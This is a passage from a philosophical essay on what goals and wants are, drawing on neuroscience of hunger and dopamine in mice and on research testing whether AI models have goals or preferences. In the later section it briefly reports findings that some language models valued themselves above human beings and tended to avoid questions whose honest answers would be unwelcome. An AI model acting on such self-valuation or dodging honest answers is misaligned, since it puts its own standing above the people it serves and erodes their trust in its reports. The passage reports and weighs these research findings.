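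Fulda illustrates the second with a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah would have turned left, and if it had run straight on, so would the cheetah. A full account of nerves and muscles explains how the cheetah turned, but the goal explains why it turned *that* way rather than another, and what it would have done if things had gone differently. The same kind of explanation works for an amoeba hunting smaller organisms, though its machinery is quite different. It also works for Dennett's stockbroker, who would have placed his order one way or another.

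The feedback account can say where a goal is located, because an engineer can draw the feedback loop. In a device as simple as a thermostat, though, the drawing explains nearly everything, and citing a goal adds little. The historical accounts locate purposes among past causes, which are also natural, but they handle the cheetah less well. Suppose a duplicate cheetah forms by chance in the middle of a hunt. On these accounts it has no goal, because it lacks the relevant past. Yet it turns left when the gazelle does, for all the same reasons as the original, and denying it a goal would rule out an explanation that works equally well for both animals.

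The self-maintenance account does best on location, as Fulda acknowledges, but he thinks it fails the second requirement, because if being an agent is just having a certain causal organisation, we can explain everything by that organisation without mentioning goals. The interpretation account, by contrast, shows how much we would lose without goals but leaves almost entirely open what has to be inside an agent. Fulda finds the same weakness in the ecological account of the philosopher Denis Walsh, which takes goal-directed behaviour as a basic fact about organisms. Fulda proposes using both approaches in turn. We first identify agents by how they behave, repeatedly reaching an end by whatever means the circumstances require. We then look for the organisation that makes this behaviour possible, which Fulda uses closure of constraints to describe.

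This is a sensible division of labour, but only the second stage bears on robots. A cleaning robot shows the cheetah's pattern in a modest form. If someone moves its charger to the left, the robot turns left. Fulda would not call it an agent, because he holds that design fixes a machine's goals from outside and so makes them derivative. That reason concerns where the goals came from, whereas closure of constraints concerns how the thing is organised now, and a designed thing could have that organisation. The laboratory-made cat that Rosenblueth and his colleagues imagined would have designers, but it would also digest its food, heal its wounds and starve if it caught nothing. If design makes goals derivative, this cat hunts mice on behalf of its makers, who may not care about mice at all. It is much easier to believe that the cat hunts for itself, like any other cat, as it does if organisation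 is what counts.

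## What experiments on brains show about wanting and intending

Most naturalists think that an animal's wants depend on its brain. If they are right, a physical change to the brain should be able to change what the animal wants. Experimenters have to intervene on the brain to test this, because activity recorded while somebody wants something might be an effect of the want. They have removed a single chemical, switched on a few hundred cells, or passed current through the brains of awake patients, then observed what the animal did or what the patient reported. Much of the evidence comes from mice and rats, whose wants researchers have to infer from behaviour.

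### Mice that stop eating

Dopamine is a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others. Zhou and Palmiter bred mice that couldn't make dopamine (*Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, 1995). They disabled a gene that cells need to make both dopamine and a related chemical, noradrenaline, and then restored it in the cells that make noradrenaline. A few weeks after birth, the mice became sluggish and stopped feeding. Within minutes of being injected with L-DOPA, which the body converts into dopamine, they were more active and ate more than normal mice. Their dopamine cells looked normal, which suggests that mice need dopamine to run the circuits for feeding rather than to build them. Palmiter's *Dopamine Signaling in the Dorsal Striatum Is Essential for Motivated Behaviors* (2008) reports that without treatment these mice starve by four weeks of age,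 and that each daily dose restores feeding for about ten hours.

A mouse that hardly moves might still want food but be unable to get it. Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006), in *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, tested such mice with two levers, only one of which delivered food. With L-DOPA, the mice learned to press the correct lever as well as normal mice did. Without it, they did not do the task. Caffeine gets these mice moving and eating, but mice given caffeine did not come to prefer the correct lever and were slower to collect the food they had earned. So lack of energy doesn't explain the whole deficit, although some of it may be a failure to learn rather than to want.

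Later work, however, suggests that mice can stay motivated to eat with very little dopamine. In *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, Fujita, Hagino and colleagues (2017) kept dopamine-deficient mice alive on L-DOPA until they were adults, then stopped the injections. One day later, when dopamine in a key brain region would be below 2 per cent of normal according to earlier measurements, the mice went to their food about as often as normal mice and spent about as long eating. They ate less, but Fujita and colleagues concluded that they had not lost their motivation to eat. The activity tests had only six mice in each group, too few to show that the two kinds behave alike, but the dopamine-deficient mice clearly went on eating.

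One difference is that Fujita and colleagues provided a soft gel, because these mice have trouble with hard pellets. Some of what looks like indifference to food may therefore be difficulty eating it. The mice may also have developed another way of controlling feeding. A drug that blocks dopamine receptors stopped normal mice from eating during the three hours of filming, but had no significant effect on the mice without dopamine. Dopamine clearly has a large effect on whether a mouse pursues food, but wanting food can't simply be having dopamine.

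### Switching hunger on

Other experiments have made animals eat when the animals had no need for food. A small group of cells in the hypothalamus, known as AgRP neurons after a protein they make, is active when a mouse is short of food. Aponte and colleagues gave these cells a light-sensitive protein so that light would make them fire. In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011), they reported that activating only 800 of these neurons made mice eat voraciously within minutes. The mice needed no training, and the light made them eat rather than drink.

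Two later experiments make it unlikely that the light triggered the movements of eating without making the mice want anything. In *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat*, the experimenters stimulated the neurons of well-fed mice for half an hour, switched the light off and only then provided food. The mice still ate more than usual, and about as much as when the light stayed on during the meal. The stimulation must have left some state that lasted until food arrived. In *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, mice with their heads held still licked up liquid food until they stopped of their own accord. Stimulation then made them lick more, in 11 sessions with four mice. So the same cells can produce chewing in one setting and licking in another, which is the kind of evidence Fulda uses to identify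 a goal.

Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, studied how the hunger neurons affect dopamine. When they activated the neurons in mice in an otherwise empty cage, average dopamine levels in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, did not rise. Activating the neurons made the dopamine response to food much larger than usual, but it did not increase the response to a plastic tube, and it reduced the response to cocaine. The effect on the response to a new chocolate-flavoured food was modest at first and grew once the mice knew the food.

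When experimenters silenced dopamine cells in mice for the first five minutes after food arrived, the mice ate less over the next half hour. Silencing the cells from the tenth to the fifteenth minute made no difference. When the experimenters silenced the cells only as a mouse approached the food, it made as many approaches as before but ate much less. This suggests that going to the food and eating it depend on partly different processes, though we would ordinarily explain both by one want, hunger. The work is recent, and other laboratories have not had much chance to repeat it.

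When an experimenter uses a laser to make a mouse eat food it doesn't need, the desire for the food still seems to be the mouse's rather than the experimenter's. The mouse looks for the food, chews it and has the state that explains why it does so. A want can come from somebody else and still belong to the one who has it, as a daughter's ambition can be her own even if her mother instilled it.

### Hunger is not much like a thermostat

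*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) reviews the evidence that turned most psychologists against the drive-reduction theory, which dominated thinking about motivation for much of the twentieth century. The theory treats hunger as a feedback device. When an animal's reserves fall, an unpleasant state builds up, and the animal eats until that state goes away.

Experiments suggest that animals do not eat only to correct a shortage. When experimenters delivered a full day's calories into the veins of dogs that could also eat normally, the dogs kept eating their usual amounts and became obese. Rats that could press a bar to send food straight to their stomachs did so weakly or not at all, but they learned to press it if they got a sweet taste at the same time. Rats did not eat more in a place where they had often been hungry, but a signal for food could make them eat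 even when they were full if they had learned the signal while eating hungry.

Berridge concludes that hunger works mainly by making food more attractive. The cleaning robot in the opening example works differently. Its program responds only to the battery's charge, so the robot would stop going to its dock if its owner charged the battery by a separate cable. But this is a difference in design. An engineer could write a program that made the dock more attractive as the charge fell and never quite unattractive, so that the robot would sometimes dock with a full battery. That would still leave open whether the robot wanted electricity.

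### Wanting without liking

Until the late 1980s, Berridge and most of his colleagues thought that dopamine produced pleasure. He tested this by using rats' facial reactions to measure how much they liked a taste. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine no longer tried to eat, but they reacted to sweetness exactly as before. Conversely, an electrode that promoted the release of dopamine made rats eat eagerly without making them lick their lips any more than usual.

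Berridge therefore separates liking from "wanting", which he writes in quotation marks and also calls incentive salience. "Wanting" is a surge of attraction to a reward or to a sign of it, and it need not involve conscious desire. Results from people fit the distinction. Drugs that block dopamine lowered people's ratings of how much they wanted more food, cocaine or heroin, but not their ratings of the pleasure. At least 15 per cent of patients with Parkinson's disease who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors develop compulsions to gamble, shop or pursue other activities, apparently without enjoying them more. The compulsions usually fade when doctors reduce the dose.

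He also distinguishes "wanting" from cognitive wanting, which depends on memories and on expectations about what an action will achieve. The two usually go together, but an addict may feel a strong pull towards a drug he has decided to give up. Philosophers tend to discuss cases like the man who wants his hat back and works out how to get it. The rat experiments are mostly about the pull, so they leave much of human wanting unexplained.

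Edmund Rolls doubts that wanting and liking are as separate as Berridge suggests. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes his theory that genes specify certain rewards as goals. On this theory, a single specification makes an animal both work for the reward and respond emotionally when it gets it, which explains why we usually like what we want. But wanting and liking could still separate later despite their shared origin, as they did in the rats without dopamine.

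If Berridge is right that an animal can be strongly drawn to something without any matching pleasure, then a robot could take no pleasure in reaching its charger and that alone would not show that it can't want to reach it. He also describes an experiment in which thirsty people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Those who saw happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink and would pay more for it, while those who saw angry faces poured and drank less and would pay less. Neither group reported any change in mood. The experiment shows that something unconscious can strengthen or weaken a want, but not that a creature with no feelings at all could have one, since these people presumably felt thirsty.

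### Prediction error, in brains and robots

Another theory of dopamine concerns learning. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns from rewards, and its central quantity is the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward received at this step. V(now) is the total future reward the learner predicted before the step, and V(next) is the total it predicts afterward. γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. δ (delta) is positive when things turn out better than predicted and negative when they turn out worse.

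Suppose γ is 1, a squirt of juice is worth 1, and no reward follows it, so V(next) is 0. If the juice comes as a surprise, V(now) is 0 and the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = +1. If the learner fully predicted it, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the learner predicted juice and none comes, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Now suppose a light always comes on shortly before the juice, at a time the learner can't predict. When the light comes on, there is no juice yet, but the prediction jumps from 0 to 1, so the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = +1. So with learning, the positive error moves from the juice to the light.

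To learn, the program adds a fraction of the error to its old prediction. If the fraction is a tenth, the first squirt raises the prediction from 0 to 0.1. The next squirt gives an error of 0.9 and raises the prediction to 0.19, and so on towards 1.

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) compared this quantity with recordings from dopamine cells in monkeys. The cells fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly. After the monkeys learned that a signal predicted the juice, the cells fired at the signal instead of the juice. If the juice failed to come, their firing dropped when it was due. Researchers have since found similar patterns in mice and rats. The match is impressive because computer scientists had worked out the rule to make programs learn.

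Engineers can train a robot with the same rule, for example by giving it a reward of 1 whenever it reaches its charger. But using the same rule doesn't guarantee having the same want. A program that only watches other people's chess games can learn to predict who will win by correcting the same kind of error in the same way, yet it does nothing to help either side. The rule also doesn't determine what counts as a reward. A line of code sets the robot's reward, whereas food is rewarding to the mouse at least partly because of a bodily need that acts through the hunger neurons.

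In one of Berridge's experiments, rats learned that a metal lever appeared just before a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they shrank away from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats' bodies lose salt, a condition these rats had never been in. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted the salt in their new condition. On the simple rule, if training had given the lever a value of −1, it would keep that value until the rats tasted the salt again and found it better than predicted, but their behaviour changed before then.

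So the rule can't fully explain wanting, even in rats. One remedy is to let the body's present state change the value of a signal directly, and an engineer could program a robot that way. The 2026 findings of Bacharach and colleagues also suggest that hunger changes the size of the dopamine response to food. The same hunger signal increased the response to food and reduced the response to cocaine, which makes it harder to treat dopamine as a general-purpose measure of reward, though the findings don't overturn the prediction-error theory.

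### Intentions in the operating theatre

Surgeons sometimes keep patients awake during brain operations and stimulate the exposed surface to find out what each part does. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, did this with seven patients who were having tumours removed. Stimulating the right inferior parietal region, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move the opposite hand, arm or foot. On the left side, it made them intend to move their lips or talk. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, but recordings from their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients move, but they firmly denied that they had.

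*Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* (Yong, 2009) describes a patient who said he felt a desire to lick his lips. After a stronger pulse, he said that he had moved his mouth and talked, and asked what he had said. The patients used words such as "will" and "wanting to" without prompting. When Itzhak Fried stimulated another region, the supplementary motor area, in 1991, his patients instead felt an urge to move that seemed to go beyond their own will, and enough current made them move.

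These patients were few and had brain tumours, which can change how the surrounding brain is organised. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* raises this concern about one patient, whose tumour was near the stimulated spot. In that paper's own experiment, magnetic pulses applied through the skull over the posterior parietal cortex produced no sensation of movement. But the experiment mostly targeted a different spot, used shorter pulses and did not test for intentions. Calling the region the source of intentions would also be too simple. *Selective Inhibition of Volitional Hand Movements* (Desmurget, Richard and colleagues, 2018) later found that stimulating another part of the parietal cortex inhibited voluntary hand movements.

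It isn't clear that the patients had intentions. People who intend to lick their lips normally do so if they can, but these patients didn't move even when the current was strong. Perhaps the electrode produced only the feeling that goes with intending. The premotor patients moved without that feeling, and their movements, like the slip of Davidson's climber, weren't actions. So the experiment separates the feeling of intending from the movement, but it may not have produced the intention that ordinarily connects them.

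Yong thinks results like these challenge Descartes's view that the mind exists outside the physical world. They rule out a mind that the brain can't affect, but Descartes thought that body and soul acted on each other, so he would have expected a current in the brain to produce a desire in the soul. Naturalists expect the same result, whether they identify a want with a specific property of human brains or with whatever plays a certain causal role. To choose between these two naturalist views, we need to know what else could play that role, and we can't learn that by changing a human brain.

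### A model of a whole fly brain

These experiments fall far short of a complete account of how a brain produces behaviour, so researchers seeking one have turned to smaller brains. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a computer model of an adult fruit fly's brain using a map of more than 125,000 neurons and some 50 million connections, along with each neuron's likely chemical signal. Each neuron in the model adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. The researchers did not train the model to behave like a fly.

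When researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which of them a fly needs to begin feeding. It also predicted which neurons would make the fly extend its mouthparts, and the researchers checked this by activating those neurons in living flies. The model's predictions were also good for part of the grooming circuit.

The model leaves out most of what the mouse experiments studied. It has no hunger, no slow chemical signals that change how whole circuits respond, and no body that needs food. It can trace the path from a taste of sugar to the muscles of the mouth, but it can't explain why a hungry fly takes the sugar and a full one ignores it. Hunger may still be possible to model, since experimenters understand its effects on mice well enough to switch some of them on.

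### Would a complete explanation leave any room for purposes?

In 1968, the philosopher Norman Malcolm imagined a theory of the nervous system that could explain and predict every movement of a human body, except those caused by outside forces. Such a theory would do for people what Shiu and colleagues have begun to do for flies. Malcolm argued that if it were true, our wants would have no effect on what we do. *Malcolm's Argument*, course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, reconstructs his reasoning.

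Malcolm's example is a man who climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto the roof. An explanation by purposes relies on a principle like this one: if a man wants his hat back and believes that he must climb a ladder to get it, he will climb it, provided there are no countervailing factors. A neural explanation relies instead on a law that anyone whose nervous system is in a certain state will make certain movements. Malcolm thought that the first principle is true because of what wanting and believing are, so it couldn't have been false, whereas the neural law could have been. From this he argued as follows:

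1. One law is more basic than another if the second depends on the first and the first does not depend on the second.
2. A principle that cannot fail to hold does not depend on a law that could have failed.
3. So neural laws are not more basic than the principles that connect wants with actions.
4. If neural laws are not more basic, a complete neural explanation of a movement excludes an explanation by purposes.
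5. So if every human movement has a complete neural explanation, nobody ever acts because of what they want.

He illustrated the first step with hunger. Suppose going without food always causes hunger, but only by starving the body's cells, and starved cells cause hunger whether or not the person has eaten. Then the law about cells is more basic, because the law about meals holds only when the law about cells does.

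The argument is weakest where it moves from principles to particular cases. Even if nothing could make it false that people who want their hats tend to fetch them, something in a particular man's brain could still make it true that he wants his hat. Similarly, a poison by definition harms those who swallow enough of it, but chemists can still explain why arsenic is a poison and how it killed somebody. The experiments on mice concern particular cases. L-DOPA affects whether a particular mouse pursues food at a particular time, without changing any principle about what hungry animals do.

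The proviso about countervailing factors causes Malcolm another difficulty. Desmurget's patients said they wanted to move, but they stayed still. To protect the principle, Malcolm would have to say either that they didn't really want to move or that something stopped them. We could find out which only by studying their brains. So even if the principle is necessarily true, we sometimes need neural facts to know when it applies.

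Step 4 is also doubtful. Alvin Goldman replied in 1969 that the two kinds of explanation are compatible if laws of nature link wants to neural states, because both could then be part of a true account of the same movement. Kim's objection that this gives one movement two causes applies here too, as does the reply to it. Dennett's example of the stockbroker and the Martians suggests another defence, that the two explanations answer different questions.

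Malcolm concluded that if mechanism is true and excludes intentions, nobody can assert it, because asserting something is acting with an intention. This is a problem for the mechanist only if complete neural explanations do exclude intentions, which is the point in dispute.

The course notes apply Malcolm's argument to machines. Every movement of a machine has a complete explanation in terms of its parts, so on Malcolm's reasoning no machine ever acts autonomously. But the same reasoning would apply to any person whose movements had a complete neural explanation. To deny autonomy to robots but not to people on these grounds, someone would have to show that human movements have no such explanation. It isn't enough that nobody has written one yet, because a person's brain and reasons for acting are the same whether or not anyone has studied them.

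## How researchers test whether a machine has goals

Developers can inspect every number in an AI system and still not know what, if anything, it is trying to do. Most of its dispositions come from training, which produces billions of numbers, none of them labelled as a goal. Researchers therefore test for goals much as psychologists do with animals. They measure how the machine behaves, make it choose between options, and look for internal states that steer what it does.

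### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a numerical measure based on Dennett's intentional stance, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). On its definition, a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing it is pursuing that outcome.

Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. We first pick the decision to examine, which is the way the mouse goes, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Getting the cheese counts as +1 and missing it as −1. We then work out how a mouse that was after the cheese would behave. A clumsy mouse might be after it too, so the definition allows for every level of success. For each level, it takes the most random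 behaviour that reaches that average utility, so that we assume nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it does. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.) Finally, we choose whichever of these models best predicts the real mouse and ask how much better it does than a coin toss:

MEG = max over q of E[ln q(a | s) − ln(1/n)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action the system takes, n is the number of actions available, and q(a | s) is the probability a model assigns to that action in that situation. E is the average over what the system actually does. If there are several decisions, we add up their terms.

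If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the model's predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives each choice a probability of 0.5, and ln 0.5 is about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.19 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A mouse that moved at random would score 0, and one that always went towards the cheese would score about 0.69.

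A score of 0.69 means that each choice is twice as probable if the mouse is after the cheese as it would be by chance. With a score of 0.19, each choice is typically only about 1.2 times as probable, but these ratios multiply, so ten choices together are typically about 7 times as probable.

Suppose the weather leaves a room either too cold or warm enough each hour, and a thermostat always turns the heating on in the first case and off in the second. Because it always takes the one best action, it scores the maximum of 0.69 nats per decision, or about 16.6 over a day of 24 decisions. The mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores far less per decision. If the thermostat were wired backwards, so that it heated the room only when it was already warm, it would score exactly the same. MacDermott and colleagues point out that behaviour which reliably defeats a goal is as unlikely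 to be an accident as behaviour which reliably achieves it. They suggest that anyone who dislikes this result could give such systems a negative score.

The thermostat scores well because the measure compares the goal only with chance. It does not compare the goal with a mechanical explanation, that the thermostat closes a switch whenever its sensor reads below 20 degrees, which predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues mention earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others that makes a fairer comparison by estimating how likely it is that a system is an agent rather than "just a device". They also describe MEG as a measure of the evidence that a system is pursuing a goal, and they prefer degrees of goal-directedness to a sharp line between agents and everything else. A follower of Dennett could accept the thermostat's score on those terms, but the score does not measure how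 much the thermostat wants a warm room.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated agent crossing a grid of 40 squares. The agent had to get from one corner to another without falling off a cliff, while a wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. The more often it moved at random, the lower it scored. When one move in ten was random, it scored 2.4 for pursuing the reward the experimenters had set, and when half were random, it scored 0.2.

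The experimenters then made the task easier by enlarging the target. An agent that behaved perfectly scored 37.8 with one target square but only 16.8 with three, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. When the algorithm could search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between about 32 and 35 however large the target was. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so it looked as if it wanted those squares in particular. The experimenters knew that it had earned the same reward for all of them. An observer of an animal or a language model might not have known this, and would then have attributed a narrower goal than the one rewarded in training.

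The score also depends on which outcomes the researchers think of measuring. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, if we count "doing exactly that" as a goal. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say there would be little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. A low score also doesn't show that a system has no goal, since the researchers may have overlooked the outcome it is pursuing.

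The score can also change when circumstances change. If someone puts a lamp beside the thermostat, its warmth keeps the heating from ever coming on. If the room is cold half the time, the thermostat is then right only half the time, and its score for keeping the room comfortable falls to zero. A person who wanted a warm room would feel the cold and move the lamp. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a system's true goals might be those that still predict its behaviour when conditions change, but they leave this for later work. That would be a better test than the score itself, because it is closer to what people usually mean when they say someone really wants something.

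### What language models choose

Researchers can ask a language model what it would prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of short descriptions of possible events and asked which event they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The 500 descriptions included "You receive a pet parrot" and one in which AIs gain the legal right to own property.

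The researchers wanted to know whether a single utility function could account for a model's answers. This is possible only if the preferences are consistent. If a model prefers the parrot to a bicycle and the bicycle to a cake, it must not prefer the cake to the parrot, because that would form a cycle. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because three items give three pairs to compare, and two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent.

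Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so Mazeika and colleagues treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts its input into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The better a set of such curves fits the answers, the more coherent the preferences are. Larger models were more coherent and also more decisive. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". They report some alarming values too, including cases in which a model valued itself above human beings.

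The coherence is impressive, but it is weak evidence that the models want anything. A guidebook can rank 500 hotels coherently without wanting anything. Mazeika and colleagues think that coherence across so many different comparisons counts against the models merely parroting opinions. But people's writing contains fairly stable rankings of good and bad events, and a larger model should be better at reproducing them, so we would expect coherence to grow with size whether or not the models wanted anything. The cases in which models valued themselves above people are harder to explain this way, although the models could have learned this from the many stories about machines that do.

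The study also relied mainly on what the models said they would prefer. The researchers presented each pair of outcomes in both orders and combined the answers. This keeps a habit of answering "A" from looking like a preference, but it makes a model with that habit look indifferent between the outcomes, when it may have no attitude to them at all.

A preference should stay the same when the choice is reworded. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes a way to test this by rewording choices and placing them in different contexts. One choice is between a treatment that saves 100 people for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving 300. The expected number of people saved is the same, so a preference between the two should depend only on the chooser's attitude to risk. If describing the first treatment differently changes the answer, the original answer depended partly on the wording.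 People often fail such tests too, so a model that fails may still have preferences, but we can't infer them from its answer to a single question.

A model can also rank options consistently but give inconsistent numbers for how much better one is than another. It might say that a traveller would pay £40 more for flight A than for flight B, £40 more for B than for C, but only £20 more for A than for C. The ranking is consistent, but no set of values fits all three answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgments about flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. The questions were about a person's preferences rather than the model's own, so the results don't contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues. But they are a reason not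 to assume that a model uses the utility function researchers fit to its answers.

Economists usually trust what people do more than what they say. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle to 20 models by having them carry out the tasks they chose. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. They tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. They also preferred tasks whose ideal answers resemble what they write when left to write freely, which the researchers call "leisure"-seeking. These preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models, and Wang and colleagues argue that the training objectives don't explain many of them.

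This is better evidence than a questionnaire, because the choice determines what the model does next. But a person who chooses a long, dull task has to spend time on it and be bored, and it isn't clear that the choice has any downside for a model. The leisure result may also have occurred simply because a language model works by producing probable text, and a task that resembles its usual output is a more probable choice. That tendency might still count as a preference under the simplest action-based theory of desire.

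If a model wants an outcome, the prospect of getting it should affect the model's behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) treats this link as something to test, and describes a gap between models' measured utilities and their behavior. It reviews earlier work in which models often endorsed one position and acted on another. In one set of experiments, measured preferences matched the models' advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well the models performed tasks.

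People also don't always act on what they say they want. A man may sincerely want to get fit and never go to the gym. But he also shows that he wants it by feeling guilty, envying his fitter friends and buying running shoes, whereas a model's answer to a forced choice may be the only evidence that it prefers anything. On the action-based theory, a ranking that affects only the answers to questions about rankings is not a want.

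### Looking for goals inside the network

Two goals that have always gone together can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a robot learned by trial and error to reach its charger, and the charger always stood under a window. The robot might be heading for the charger or for the light. Researchers could move the charger and watch where the robot goes, but they can't test every change in advance. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that if researchers could work out what algorithm a network has learned, they might be able to tell which outcomes it pursues, even in conditions it has never been in. In 2024 they described this research as still at an early stage.

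Researchers can search for a goal inside a network in two steps. They first record the network's activity in many situations and check whether a simple formula can recover something from it, such as the position of a robot's charger. If it can, the information is there, but the network may not use it. So they then alter the activity and see what the machine does. If they change the part that seems to encode the charger's position so that it encodes a different one, and the robot drives there, that part helps to steer the robot. Experimenters followed the same logic when they switched on the hunger neurons of well-fed mice.

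*Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) describes a study of this kind by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models had learned representations of space and time. Some individual neurons reliably encoded coordinates, and the representations persisted when the researchers varied the prompts. This is more relevant to whether a model has beliefs than to whether it has wants, because a robot could store an accurate map of a house without having any tendency to go anywhere in it.

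Mazeika and colleagues come closer to saying that models want things. They claim that models develop internal structures through which they rank outcomes and make choices. They also modified a model's utilities to match the values of a citizens' assembly, and report that its political bias fell even in situations outside the training. Because changing some answers changed others, the result suggests that the answers depend on something in common, but it doesn't show that this is a goal. A film critic's brain must contain something that lets her rank films consistently, but she may not want to watch any of them. The decisive experiment would alter the ranking inside a language-model agent and test whether it then worked towards a different outcome when nobody was asking about its preferences.

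MacDermott and colleagues hope to combine the internal and behavioural approaches by measuring how goal-directed a network is towards outcomes represented in its internal states. This would reduce the risk of measuring the wrong outcome, because the candidates would come from the network rather than from the researchers.

### Whether language-model agents have desires

Some machines have their goals written in English. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes software agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent combines a language model with a text file. The file starts with the agent's occupation, relationships and goals, and the agent adds descriptions of what it observes. The program picks out important entries and gives them to the language model, which draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan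 for the day. The agent follows the plan and revises it if something unexpected happens.

One agent's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of the town, invited them all, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked their suggestions into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the best candidate for the agent's desire is the sentence in its file that records the goal, and that the best candidates for its beliefs are the file's other sentences. They then examine what each of the main theories of belief and desire implies about such agents.

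Action-based theories imply that the agent wanted a party, because it acted in ways likely to produce one if its file was accurate. Davidson's and Dennett's theories imply this too, because it would be hard to explain what all those conversations had in common without that goal. Some philosophers add that a desire directs attention, and the Smallville agents consult their goals when deciding which new observations to focus on. Other theories require internal representations as well as the right behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that almost all the theories they consider allow agents of this kind to have beliefs and desires.

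The exceptions are theories that involve consciousness. An agent that feels nothing has no desires on theories like Strawson's, which tie desire to pleasure. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that belief involves dispositions to have conscious experiences, among other dispositions, which would make an unconscious agent a borderline believer at best. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act from duty without taking pleasure in it. They add that if intelligent aliens arrived, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires before we knew whether they were conscious.

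Both replies are reasonable, but the result of counting theories depends on which theories are on the list. Accounts that require an agent to maintain itself are not about belief and desire, and they give the opposite answer. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie 2026), a survey of views about AI agency, includes the example of Barandiaran and Almendros, who apply the conditions for minimal agency to large language models and conclude that current ones are not agents. Philosophers also developed most of the theories on the list to explain people and animals, so they had no reason to exclude a machine that can fluently describe a character's wants and then act them out.

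That possibility is the main difficulty with the Smallville case. A novelist can work out what a character who wants to hold a party would do next without wanting a party herself, and the language model in Smallville does something similar when it writes the day's plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can answer that the desire belongs to the whole agent, including its file and its simulated body, rather than to the language model alone. This description is better, because a character in a novel has no dispositions apart from what the novelist writes, whereas the party planner goes on inviting people without anyone composing the story. But the agent's world also consists of text, and a party there is only more text. A robot that used the same design to plan a real party would be a more convincing case.

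### List's three conditions

List asks the more demanding question of whether an AI system could have free will. He sets three conditions. The system must be an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of states like beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning that it could act in different ways. And it must have causal control, meaning that its intentional states make the difference to what it does. He thinks a judge uses much the same conditions to distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker.

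List asks whether the best explanation of a system's behaviour is that it meets the conditions for agency. Dennett's approach is similar, but he holds, roughly, that being an agent just is being predictable as one. List is a realist about agency, so he treats a successful explanation as evidence that the system is an agent, in the same way that the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

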